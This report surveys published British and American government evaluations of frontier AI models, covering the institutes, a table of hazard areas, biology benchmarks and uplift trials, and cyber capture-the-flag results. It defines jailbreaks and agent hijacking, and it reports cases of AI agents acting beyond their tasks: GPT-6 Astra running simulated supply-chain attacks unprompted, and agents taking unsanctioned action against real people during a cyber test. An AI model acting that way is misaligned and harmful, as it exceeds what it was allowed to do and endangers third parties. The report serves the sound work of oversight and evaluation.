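# Risk areas in published government evaluations of frontier AI models

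## The evaluators, their published reports and the areas each report covers

Frontier models are the general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time. The companies that build them test them for dangerous abilities and publish some of the results. The British and American governments also run tests, with their own staff and partly with their own test material, and publish some of the results. Their reports cover different kinds of possible harm, called hazard areas here (the government institutes usually write "domains"). Two reports from late 2024 each cover biology, hacking and software engineering. Others cover only hacking, and two American reports measure how often a Chinese model repeats the positions of the Chinese Communist Party.

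### The two institutes

The British evaluator is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and changed "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. According to the dated list of posts on its website, AISI had begun testing models before their release by February 2024, and it published its first results in May 2024, when its technical team had more than 30 researchers. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, it now has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart.

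The American evaluator began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). The Biden administration created it in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*). The center stayed inside NIST, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

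The body took its third name in autumn 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). Its official page is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Every American report in the table below came out under one of the two earlier names.

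In April 2026 the White House removed the new head of the body behind these names, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days into the job, according to Transformer. By November the body had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

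Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, so early access depends on agreements. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test advanced models jointly and to share research, staff and access to models. In August US AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The first two joint reports, published that November and December, cover one model from each company.

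Both institutes have since signed agreements with more companies. The UK institute signed a new memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026, in addition to its voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let government testers examine models before and after release, in classified settings if necessary. According to Transformer, the Department of Commerce took down its web page about these three agreements within the month, without explanation.

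### What "pre-deployment" meant in 2024

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model before its developer releases it to the public. Only a minority of the government reports published so far cover such evaluations. The two clearest cases are the technical reports on the joint evaluations of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

In both cases the institutes had access for a limited period. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI describe four steps. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a "development set" of tasks and read the results by hand, looking for anything in the set-up that had held the model back. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments, ran the full set, and finally reviewed and wrote up the results, correcting a few late bugs. The early rounds were meant to imitate real users, who have time to find out how to get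 the most from a model.

The same procedure needed a second round for o1 because the early version that OpenAI supplied had trouble calling software tools and formatting its output, and problems remained after the first full run. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that staff went back to the development set, reduced the errors and ran everything again.

The two institutes ran separate tests but worked together on methods and on interpreting the findings. For o1, US AISI also brought in outside specialists. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* lists their agencies: the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency for hacking, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security for biology.

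"Pre-deployment" refers to when the testing took place. The developers received the initial findings before release, but even these two reports were published about two to four weeks after it. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and the joint report followed on 19 November. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the report on it followed on 18 December.

In each case, the institutes tested a pre-deployment version of the model, and they warn that an updated version might give different results. The version of o1 they tested lacked the full set of mitigations that OpenAI planned for the public one. Limited time and spending also lowered the results. The institutes spent much less on the tasks than it would have cost to have a person do them, and because the testing period was short, they thought real-world users would probably find further techniques that improve the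 model's performance.

These limits explain the disclaimer near the front of both reports, where the institutes write that readers should not take the results as an indication of whether the model, or any part of it, is "safe or appropriate for release". They give nearly the same reasons in both. The tests cover a limited set of domains, the findings are preliminary, the methods are still changing, and judging the size or likelihood of a risk would require considering factors the tests leave out. The institutes also decline to endorse any model or to offer their comparisons as a reliable ranking. These two public bodies measured some of a model's abilities, told the company what they had found, and left the release decision to the company. A "pre-deployment evaluation" was therefore not an approval procedure like a regulator's review of a new drug, although the phrase sounds like one.

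### Capability, safeguard and behaviour tests

Government evaluators ask three different questions about a model, and a single hazard area can involve more than one of them.

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. In the simplest kind, testers give the model questions with known answers and count how many it gets right. In a more elaborate kind, the model works as an agent, meaning it can use software tools and take many steps towards a goal. The testers' program sends the model a description of the task, a list of the tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with a proposed action. The program carries out that action in a sealed-off virtual computer, adds the outcome to the record and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model reaches the goal or runs out of steps.

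Evaluators often report scores on such tasks as Pass@N, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in N attempts. The measure suits tasks where users can easily see whether an attempt has worked, because they would try again after a failure. It also gives much higher scores than a single attempt. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A Pass@10 score from one report therefore cannot be compared directly with a Pass@1 score from another.

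Small test sets also make scores less precise. The 2024 reports give a standard error with their averages, calculated as the standard deviation of the scores across tasks divided by (roughly) the square root of the number of tasks. US AISI used a public set of 40 hacking challenges. A model that solves half of them has a standard error of about eight percentage points, so a lead of three or four points over another model on that set means very little. The institutes note in the o1 report that the standard error leaves out how far the scores would shift with a different agent design.

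To interpret a score, evaluators run the same test on reference models that are already available, to see whether the new model adds anything to what the public can get. For the upgraded Sonnet, these were the previous Sonnet, OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the institutes had tuned their agents to work well with the two Sonnet versions in particular. They defend this as the cautious choice when the worry is that the new model might be much stronger than the others, but it could also produce score differences unrelated to ability.

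Evaluators test a model's safeguards by trying to get round its built-in refusals, usually with a jailbreak, a prompt written to make the model answer a request it would normally refuse. A related attack on agents is agent hijacking (also known as indirect prompt injection), in which the attacker plants instructions in an email or document that the agent will read, so that it follows them instead of doing its user's task.

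Capability and safeguard tests require opposite settings, as in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese model. CAISI ran the capability tests on the American reference models with their system-level safeguards off, because evaluators can't tell whether a model could do a task it refuses. For the safeguard tests, it used the publicly available versions with the safeguards on. The capability scores for American models in such a report therefore come from less restricted versions than the ones on sale.

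Safeguard tests have limited meaning for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, because users can remove the refusals entirely. CAISI therefore treats its results on GLM-5.2's refusals as a lower bound on how easy misuse would be.

Behaviour tests examine what a model does unasked. If testers order an agent to break into a software supplier to reach the supplier's customers, its success is a finding about capability. The same attack is a finding about behaviour if the agent was given a different job with no mention of the supplier, and it raises a concern even when users have no bad intentions. The UK institute has published both kinds of results on American models.

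### The reports since 2024

After o1, the two institutes published separately, and the American one turned to Chinese developers. Its first report on them, dated 30 September 2025, covers three DeepSeek models that were already public (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* lists the report's topics, which include hacking, software engineering, jailbreaks, agent hijacking and Chinese Communist Party narratives. The report also covers the models' price and downloads, which are hardly hazards in themselves.

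In November 2025 CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model released on 6 November by the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and published the results on 12 December. The report again includes political questions and adoption figures but has no jailbreak or hijacking tests. A third report, published on 1 May 2026, is on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model that CAISI tested in April. It covers capability in five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and includes a cost comparison, but has no political or safeguard tests.

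CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, covers safeguards again. Its cover is dated 8 July, but it quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so CAISI must have finished it after the cover date. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, their first joint report since the one on o1. It evaluates another Moonshot model and deals almost entirely with hacking.

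The reports the UK institute has published on its own mostly cover American models, one subject at a time. In November 2025 it reported on tests for misaligned behaviour in three Anthropic models, including a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5. In spring 2026 it published evaluations of the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks in simulations without being told to. The institute used a pre-release version of the model, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

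### The table and its coding rule

The table sorts these eleven publications by hazard area. An area is "covered" if the evaluator published a result in it, whether reassuring or alarming. It is "tested, not published" if the evaluator states that it ran tests but is withholding the findings. Otherwise it is "absent". The table codes the UK institute's single-subject posts by the subject the institute gives in the title and summary.

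"Autonomy" covers both engineering tasks and unrequested actions, and each cell specifies which. Software engineering scores count towards it, even though CAISI presents them as part of a model's general performance, because the 2024 reports used the same sort of task under the heading of software and AI development. General science quizzes include some biology questions but do not count as biology, because they measure academic knowledge across several sciences and were not designed to show whether a model could help with a biological weapon.

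| Model and date of publication | Evaluator | Already public when tested? | Biology and chemistry | Cyber | Autonomy | Safeguards | Political answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded (Nov 2024) | US AISI and UK AISI | No | US: covered; UK: tested, not published | Covered | Covered (engineering) | Covered | Absent |
| o1 (Dec 2024) | US AISI and UK AISI | No | US: covered; UK: tested, not published | Covered | Covered (engineering) | Absent | Absent |
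| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (Sept 2025) | CAISI | Yes | Absent | Covered | Covered (engineering) | Covered | Covered |
| Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | UK AISI | Opus 4.5: no; others: unclear | Absent | Absent | Covered (unrequested actions) | Absent | Absent |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Dec 2025) | CAISI | Yes | Absent | Covered | Covered (engineering) | Absent | Covered |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | UK AISI | Unclear | Absent | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent |
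| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | UK AISI | Unclear | Absent | Covered | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | CAISI | Yes | Absent | Covered | Covered (engineering) | Absent | Absent |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | CAISI | Yes | Absent | Covered | Covered (engineering) | Covered | Absent |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | UK AISI and CAISI | Yes, but weights not yet out | Absent | Covered | Absent | Covered | Absent |
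| GPT-6 Astra (Sept 2026) | UK AISI | No | Absent | Absent | Covered (unrequested actions) | Absent | Absent |

In the first row, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* names four areas: biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and safeguard efficacy. Both institutes published results for the last three, so those cells read "covered". In biology, US AISI published its scores on a set of research questions, while UK AISI wrote that it was not publishing its findings "at this time". The biology cell therefore has two codes, to show that US AISI published results and that UK AISI did the work but withheld its findings. Neither institute reported asking the model political questions, so the last cell reads "absent".

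The o1 row has the same split in biology but one area fewer, as the institutes list three domains for o1 and safeguards are not among them. Their list of methods for o1 also omits "red teaming", which they had used for Sonnet and in which machine-learning experts tried to write jailbreaks. The tested version of o1 lacked some of its final mitigations, which would have made a safeguard test less informative, but the institutes do not give this as the reason for leaving safeguards out.

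A few later cells are close calls. The GLM-5.2 report includes questions on sensitive biology, but its biology cell is marked "absent" because CAISI checked only whether the model would answer and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. That is a test of refusals, which belongs under safeguards. The institutes ran no separate safeguard test for Kimi K3, but they observed during the hacking tests that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw). They published that result, so the safeguards cell is marked "covered", though the coverage is much thinner than for DeepSeek. Kimi K3 is also an odd case in the third column because its assessment appeared after Moonshot released the model on 16 July but before the planned release of the weights by the 27th.

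The table's coverage is very uneven across areas. Cyber is covered in nine of the eleven rows, and the two exceptions are UK reports on behaviour. Biology is covered only in the first two rows, and only by the American evaluators. Safeguards results appear intermittently, in four rows. Political answers are covered in two rows, both CAISI reports on Chinese models. Chemistry shares a column with biology but has no published result in any row.

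The table omits some of the institutes' publications. The UK institute's first results, in May 2024, covered cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities along with safeguards, more areas than any single row above, but they were a snapshot of several models at once. The same is true of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 and its 2026 study of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. It has also published an account of agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber evaluations, which was an accident and not a planned test. In the US, FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* covers DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions on which the company Scale AI has tested roughly 30 models. CAISSI helped to develop the questions, but Scale published the results.

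### American models in American reports

No US report published since December 2024 appears to give a full pre-deployment account of an American model. All five of the later US reports in the table evaluate Chinese models that their developers had already released. American models appear in these reports for comparison, including GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 in the first DeepSeek report, and Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the GLM-5.2 report. The reports give American models' scores on hacking benchmarks, but not CAISI's findings about those models before their release.

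According to Edwards, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none. The few American reports in the table cover only a small part of this work.

Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that in the summer of 2026 administration officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented a new executive order, though the agency continued testing internally. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports still came out in July, so the instruction was either temporary or allowed exceptions. No further American report on a named model seems to have followed, and ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

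The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but, as of CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, had not released it to the public. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces draft guidance that the center released for public comment on 24 November. The guidance covers how to measure the help that a model gives its user and does not evaluate any particular model.

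The British record on American models is fuller, but it too has narrowed since 2024. Since then, the only clear cases of the institute testing an American model before release and publishing results are Opus 4.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and both publications cover only behaviour. The table marks Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as "unclear" because the institute's summaries include the findings but not whether the tests took place before release. The o1 report of December 2024 is thus the most recent in which either government published results from several hazard areas for a model tested before release.

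## Biology and chemistry: question sets and their limits

Every biology score in the two joint reports of 2024 comes from one public test, LAB-Bench, which US AISI ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then on o1. US AISI worried that a model might help someone make and use a dangerous pathogen. Much of that help would also be useful to a researcher looking for a treatment, so evaluators call such abilities "dual-use".

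### LAB-Bench and its scoring

LAB-Bench is a set of multiple-choice questions about the practical side of biological research. Most public biology tests cover textbook knowledge, and by 2024 models scored at or near expert level on many of them, so US AISI would have learned little from a new model scoring slightly higher. LAB-Bench questions may instead require a model to combine several sources or use specialist software. LAB-Bench also came with scores from PhD-level biologists, which US AISI could compare with a model's.

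The public version has 1,967 questions in eight parts. US AISI used five parts, with 1,166 questions in all. The largest, SeqQA (600 questions), covers reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences. CloningScenarios (33) covers multi-step plans for molecular cloning, in which researchers join pieces of DNA and have living cells copy the result. ProtocolQA (108) tests whether a model understands laboratory procedures and can fix or adapt them. FigQA (181) and TableQA (244) cover interpreting the figures and tables in research papers. US AISI thought that SeqQA, CloningScenarios and ProtocolQA might be especially relevant to biological risk, because work with dangerous agents uses the same techniques.

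The biologists had access to software for SeqQA and CloningScenarios, so US AISI let the models run Python code in those two parts, with packages for handling sequences, simulating cloning and designing primers (short strands of DNA that mark where copying starts). The models had no such tools for the other three parts, where US AISI did not expect tools to help.

LAB-Bench lets a test-taker decline a question by choosing "Insufficient Information". US AISI made the models pick an answer every time and counted the share they got right. The biologists had taken the test with the option to decline, so US AISI credited them with the expected score from a random guess on each question they had skipped. Suppose they answered 80 of 100 four-option questions and got 64 right. Their accuracy would be 64%, but a quarter of a point for each of the 20 skipped questions raises it to 69%. The adjusted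 score may still be a little low, since someone who is too unsure to answer can often rule out one or two options.

US AISI also ran the test the way its creators had, without tools and with the option to decline questions. The models then generally answered fewer questions than the biologists and got a smaller share of those answers right.

### Scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

US AISI published its comparisons as bar charts and short summaries, without a percentage for each part. The table gives the main results, which for SeqQA and CloningScenarios are those with Python tools. It also gives the standard error for a model that gets half the questions right.

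| LAB-Bench part | Questions | Standard error at 50% correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet against experts | o1 against experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqQA (with tools) | 600 | 2.0 points | Slightly better | Weaker |
| TableQA | 244 | 3.2 points | Similar | Similar |
| FigQA | 181 | 3.7 points | Weaker | Weaker |
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 4.8 points | Weaker | Weaker |
| CloningScenarios (with tools) | 33 | 8.7 points | Weaker | Weaker |

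On SeqQA, one of the parts most relevant to risk, Sonnet scored well below the biologists without tools, but slightly above them and all the reference models with tools. An evaluator who tested only the model without tools, as many earlier evaluators did, would have concluded that the biologists were better. US AISI and UK AISI argue that when tools help this much, the score with tools is more realistic, because real users often have similar software.

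Tools also helped o1 on SeqQA, bringing its score close to the biologists'. The early version had trouble calling tools, which may have lowered its score.

On CloningScenarios, tools had no clear effect on Sonnet and only a marginal one on o1. But o1 reached the biologists' level when US AISI and UK AISI had it try each question 20 times and scored its most frequent answer. This method is much stricter than Pass@20, which would be useless here because a model guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in 20 tries 99.7% of the time. A user could also pick the most frequent answer without knowing which one is correct. US AISI did not repeat the exercise on SeqQA because 20 tries at each of 600 questions would have required 12,000 attempts per model.

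CloningScenarios has only 33 questions, so its scores are less precise than those on the larger SeqQA. When each answer is either right or wrong, the standard error of the average is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. If p is one half, the standard error is about 9 percentage points on CloningScenarios (0.5/√33) and 2 points on SeqQA (0.5/√600). If two models' scores were independent, they would have to differ by about 25 points on CloningScenarios, or eight questions, for the gap to reach two standard errors. On SeqQA, 6 points would be enough. The true margins are probably somewhat smaller, because the models answer the same questions and tend to get the same hard ones wrong.

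o1 could therefore be much better or worse than the experts on CloningScenarios, even though it was found to reach "about human expert level" there. Tools were also found to make little difference, but a moderate improvement could easily go undetected in a part this small.

### What multiple choice leaves out

A larger set of questions would reduce the standard error, but the multiple-choice format would still be a problem. A model can sometimes find the right option by eliminating the wrong ones, without being able to produce the answer. US AISI tested this in its evaluation of o1 by rewriting five groups of 40 SeqQA questions so that the model had to supply the answer. Both o1 and the reference models generally scored lower on the rewritten questions, except in the group about how many pieces an enzyme would cut a DNA sequence into, where the options seem to give little help.

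Some of the drop came from strict marking. In one case, o1 gave the length of a piece of DNA as 380 and was marked wrong because the answer key had 379. Whether such a slip matters depends on the task, but right-or-wrong scoring counts it the same as a real misunderstanding.

Later results are in line with this. The successor to LAB-Bench uses open-ended answers and more realistic material, such as files and literature searches. *LABBench2* (2026) reports that models scored between 26% and 46% lower on it than on the original. The original scores therefore depended partly on how the questions were set.

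LAB-Bench is also limited in subject matter. In the Sonnet report, US AISI writes that it tested only practical research tasks, not knowledge of biological weapons or the ability to help with unmistakably dangerous work. It considers a multiple-choice test most useful when a model does badly, since a model that knows far less than an expert is unlikely to be much help. Once a model matches the experts, the test can no longer show whether the model would help someone complete an experiment. To find out, US AISI recommends "human uplift" studies, in which people carry out practical tasks in a laboratory and researchers measure how much AI improves their results. In the o1 report, it wrote that without such studies it remained uncertain how the model's biological abilities would translate into real-world risk.

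### A laboratory trial with novices

The largest published study of this kind is a randomised trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), did not come from a government institute. Its funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Each had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

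The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of previous hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. They worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Researchers randomly chose 77 to have access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous exchanges). The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked on their devices. All participants received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to request.

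The five tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks of growing cells, cloning DNA and producing the virus. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference on any individual task, though the AI group did better on four of the five. The gap was widest in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture gap was larger (79.7% compared with 62.5%) and statistically significant.

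With only nine successes, the trial could not show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues chose the sample size assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The data fit anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI raising it more than two and a half times.

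After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks in one statistical model. Its best estimate was that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. These analyses suggest a modest benefit and make a very large one unlikely for these models and users. They are weaker evidence than the main measure because the researchers chose the pooled analysis when they already knew how few people had succeeded.

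Hong and colleagues picked the models partly for their scores on biology benchmarks, including ProtocolQA, but in the cloning task the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model.

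A determined person may be able to get more help than this, because the models date from mid-2025 and the participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as a worst case. However, the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it split the work into separate tasks, so even the few who succeeded did not show that they could manage a whole project.

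In a study done entirely on computers, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments problems from eight sets of biology questions and tasks. Those with AI were right over 17% of the time, after statistical adjustment, against about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper reports this as 4.16 times "more accurate", but that figure is an odds ratio, and the ratio of the percentages is smaller.

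Participants used models of the same generation as in the laboratory trial, so the difference in results is probably due more to the kind of work. The models could already answer many of the questions, so a novice only had to pass the answers on. Even so, novices with AI scored 42% on LAB-Bench, while the best model on its own scored 61%. The study was also small, with only ten people doing the written and multiple-choice tasks, each sometimes with AI and sometimes without.

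### Biology and chemistry results since 2024

UK AISI has published much more on this area since the joint reports. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025, but it combines results across many systems, so it can't replace the biology findings on Sonnet and o1 that the institute withheld.

The institute wrote its own private question sets for biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions. Experts, most of them with PhDs, scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. By 2025, the best models' biology scores were up to 60% higher than the experts' in relative terms, or about 61% compared with 38%.

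According to UK AISI, models first outperformed biologists on its open-ended questions at the start of 2024. In the autumn of that year, US AISI found that both Sonnet and o1 scored below experts on most parts of LAB-Bench. Both results can be right, because UK AISI's questions include general knowledge of biology, while LAB-Bench mostly tests exact work with sequences, procedures, figures and tables. When AI can be said to have overtaken experts in biology therefore depends on which questions are used.

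UK AISI also tested skills closer to laboratory work. It asked models to write full experimental procedures and scored them out of ten for feasibility, where a score below five meant that something essential was missing. Staff tried some of the procedures in a laboratory to check the scoring. Models first wrote feasible procedures in late 2024. People without a scientific background who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. On open-ended questions about what had gone wrong in an experiment, the best models scored almost 90% higher than the experts, who scored 44%. Other AI models marked those answers, and UK AISI says that checking such automatic markers is still a significant part of its work on methods.

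The institute found that models could retrieve the DNA sequences needed to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering), but struggled to complete a whole design and, for example, joined the pieces in the wrong order. Hong and colleagues observed a similar difficulty with cloning.

UK AISI reports that in its laboratory studies, novices with access to a model can succeed at hard tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers and no success rate for people without AI. In the American trial, heavier use of the models did not predict success in cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. Even a real link between use and success would be hard to interpret, because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better in the lab.

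Chemistry had no published American result until autumn 2026, when Scale AI released DualChem. According to FedScoop, the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which national-security area to begin with. Experts wrote questions on areas such as molecular design and synthesis, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Earlier chemistry tests had concentrated on openly harmful requests, but DualChem's questions are ambiguous, such as those about a process that could produce either a useful or a dangerous material.

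The models that Scale tested were right about half the time, and the best scored around 67%. With 600 questions, that 17-point gap is far too large to be chance. FedScoop gives no result for human chemists, so it is harder to tell whether 67% is a high score. On the UK institute's chemistry questions, experts got only 48%. Scale has kept its questions private so that developers can't train on them. LAB-Bench is public, and a few participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues found some LAB-Bench questions in full online. Scale also wanted to learn how much a novice could gain from a model, but a question set can't show that unless novices take part.

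Old questions also become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, used statistics to estimate how well each question separates stronger from weaker models. It found that many questions in dual-use biology tests no longer give useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory matter more for real-world risk. The easier questions in US AISI's 2024 test might therefore add little if the test were repeated on a current model.

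None of CAISI's reports on Chinese models includes a score for biological capability. Neither its general science questions nor its refusal test on GLM-5.2 measures this. CAISI may have run other tests without publishing them. The missing score matters most for open-weight models, because users can remove the refusals and still draw on the model's biological knowledge.

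## Cyber: hacking challenges, exploit tests and simulated networks

Evaluators can test hacking more directly than biology, because they can give a model a deliberately flawed computer system and watch it try to break in, but they can't let it try to make a pathogen. Hacking ability is also dual-use, because a model that finds flaws in software can help an attacker exploit them or a developer repair them. US AISI and UK AISI wrote in the Claude 3.5 Sonnet report that the balance between attackers and defenders depends partly on factors outside the model.

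In 2024 the institutes mostly used short puzzles. By 2026 models were solving the hardest of these, and the institutes had added tests on real browser software and simulated attacks on a company network.

### Capture-the-flag tasks in 2024

Both institutes relied on capture-the-flag challenges, a format from hacking competitions. The organisers hide a "flag", usually a random string of characters, in a target system, and the contestant has to exploit the system's weaknesses to read it. A program can mark each attempt by checking the submitted string.

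UK AISI used 47 of these challenges. It took 15 from CSAW, a public competition, and its own staff and outside specialists wrote the other 32 privately. Public challenges have records of human competitors' results, which help in judging difficulty. Private ones can imitate particular kinds of misuse and are less likely to have been in a model's training data. AISI kept the prompts short, often giving little more than the address where the flag was hidden.

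Reviewers rated how much expertise a person would need in each skill a task required. The nine possible skills were finding flaws, exploiting them, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), malicious code, network operations, operating systems, knowledge of critical infrastructure, attack planning and attack execution. A "technical non-expert" has some technical background, such as a software engineer's, but little or no knowledge of security. An "apprentice" has one to three years of professional security experience, a "practitioner" has three to ten, and an "expert" is a veteran. The scale has two more levels, for moderately and well-resourced nation states, but UK AISI had no tasks at either.

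US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges that Stanford researchers collected from four professional-level competitions. It gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and limited each attempt to 100 messages. The table shows the main results from both institutes. Each report compares its model with the best reference model tested alongside it.

| Test (scores in %) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model in the Sonnet report | o1 | Best reference model in the o1 report |
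|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, technical non-expert tasks, Pass@10 | 90 | 82 | 79 | 90 |
| UK AISI, apprentice tasks, Pass@10 | 36 | 29 | 46 or 36 | 46 |
| Cybench, Pass@10 | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| Cybench, average single attempt | 26.5 | 25.8 | 34.5 | 29.8 |

Several of these gaps amount to a single task. UK AISI used 14 apprentice-level tasks for the Sonnet report, of which the new Sonnet solved five (36%) and its predecessor four (29%). On Cybench, the new Sonnet solved 13 tasks and the best reference model solved 14. The new Sonnet's clearest gain was in exploiting flaws at the non-expert level, where it solved 82% of 17 tasks, compared with 59% for its predecessor.

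The o1 report gives o1's apprentice-level score as 46% in the summary, the same as Sonnet's, but as 36% in the results section. There were 13 apprentice-level tasks by then, and 36% doesn't match any whole number of solved tasks, since four would be 31% and five would be 38%. The results section also gives 36% as o1's score for finding flaws at the apprentice level, so someone may have copied that figure into the wrong place. The difference matters little for judging o1, because with 13 tasks the standard error is about 14 points.

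On Cybench, US AISI and UK AISI found that o1 solved every task that any reference model solved, plus three cryptography tasks that none of them did. This is better evidence of an advantage for o1 than the average scores, whose error bars overlap, but it isn't conclusive. o1 and Sonnet differed on four tasks, all of which o1 solved. If the two models were equally able, all four differences would favor the same model one time in eight. Sonnet's score also rose from 32.5% to 35% when US AISI retested the same model for this comparison.

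### What ten attempts add

Extra attempts can raise a score greatly, as in the earlier example where a one-in-ten chance grew to 65%. For Sonnet on Cybench, however, Pass@10 was 32.5%, only six points above the single-attempt average of 26.5%.

If p is the chance of solving a task on one attempt, the expected Pass@N score is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^N over all the tasks, and p can differ greatly between them. If Sonnet had had a 26.5% chance on every one of the 40 tasks, it would have failed all ten attempts at a given task with probability 0.735¹⁰, or about 5%, and its Pass@10 would have been about 95%. Sonnet was instead close to a model that always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, which gets the same score from ten attempts as from one.

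Sonnet solved eight tasks on all ten attempts and another five on some of them. It failed all ten attempts on each of the other 27. If it had had even a 5% chance per attempt on those tasks, it would have solved about 11 of them at least once, so trying again would not have fixed most of its failures. Longer attempts would probably not have helped much either, since cutting the limit from 100 messages to 50 lowered Sonnet's success rate by less than 1%.

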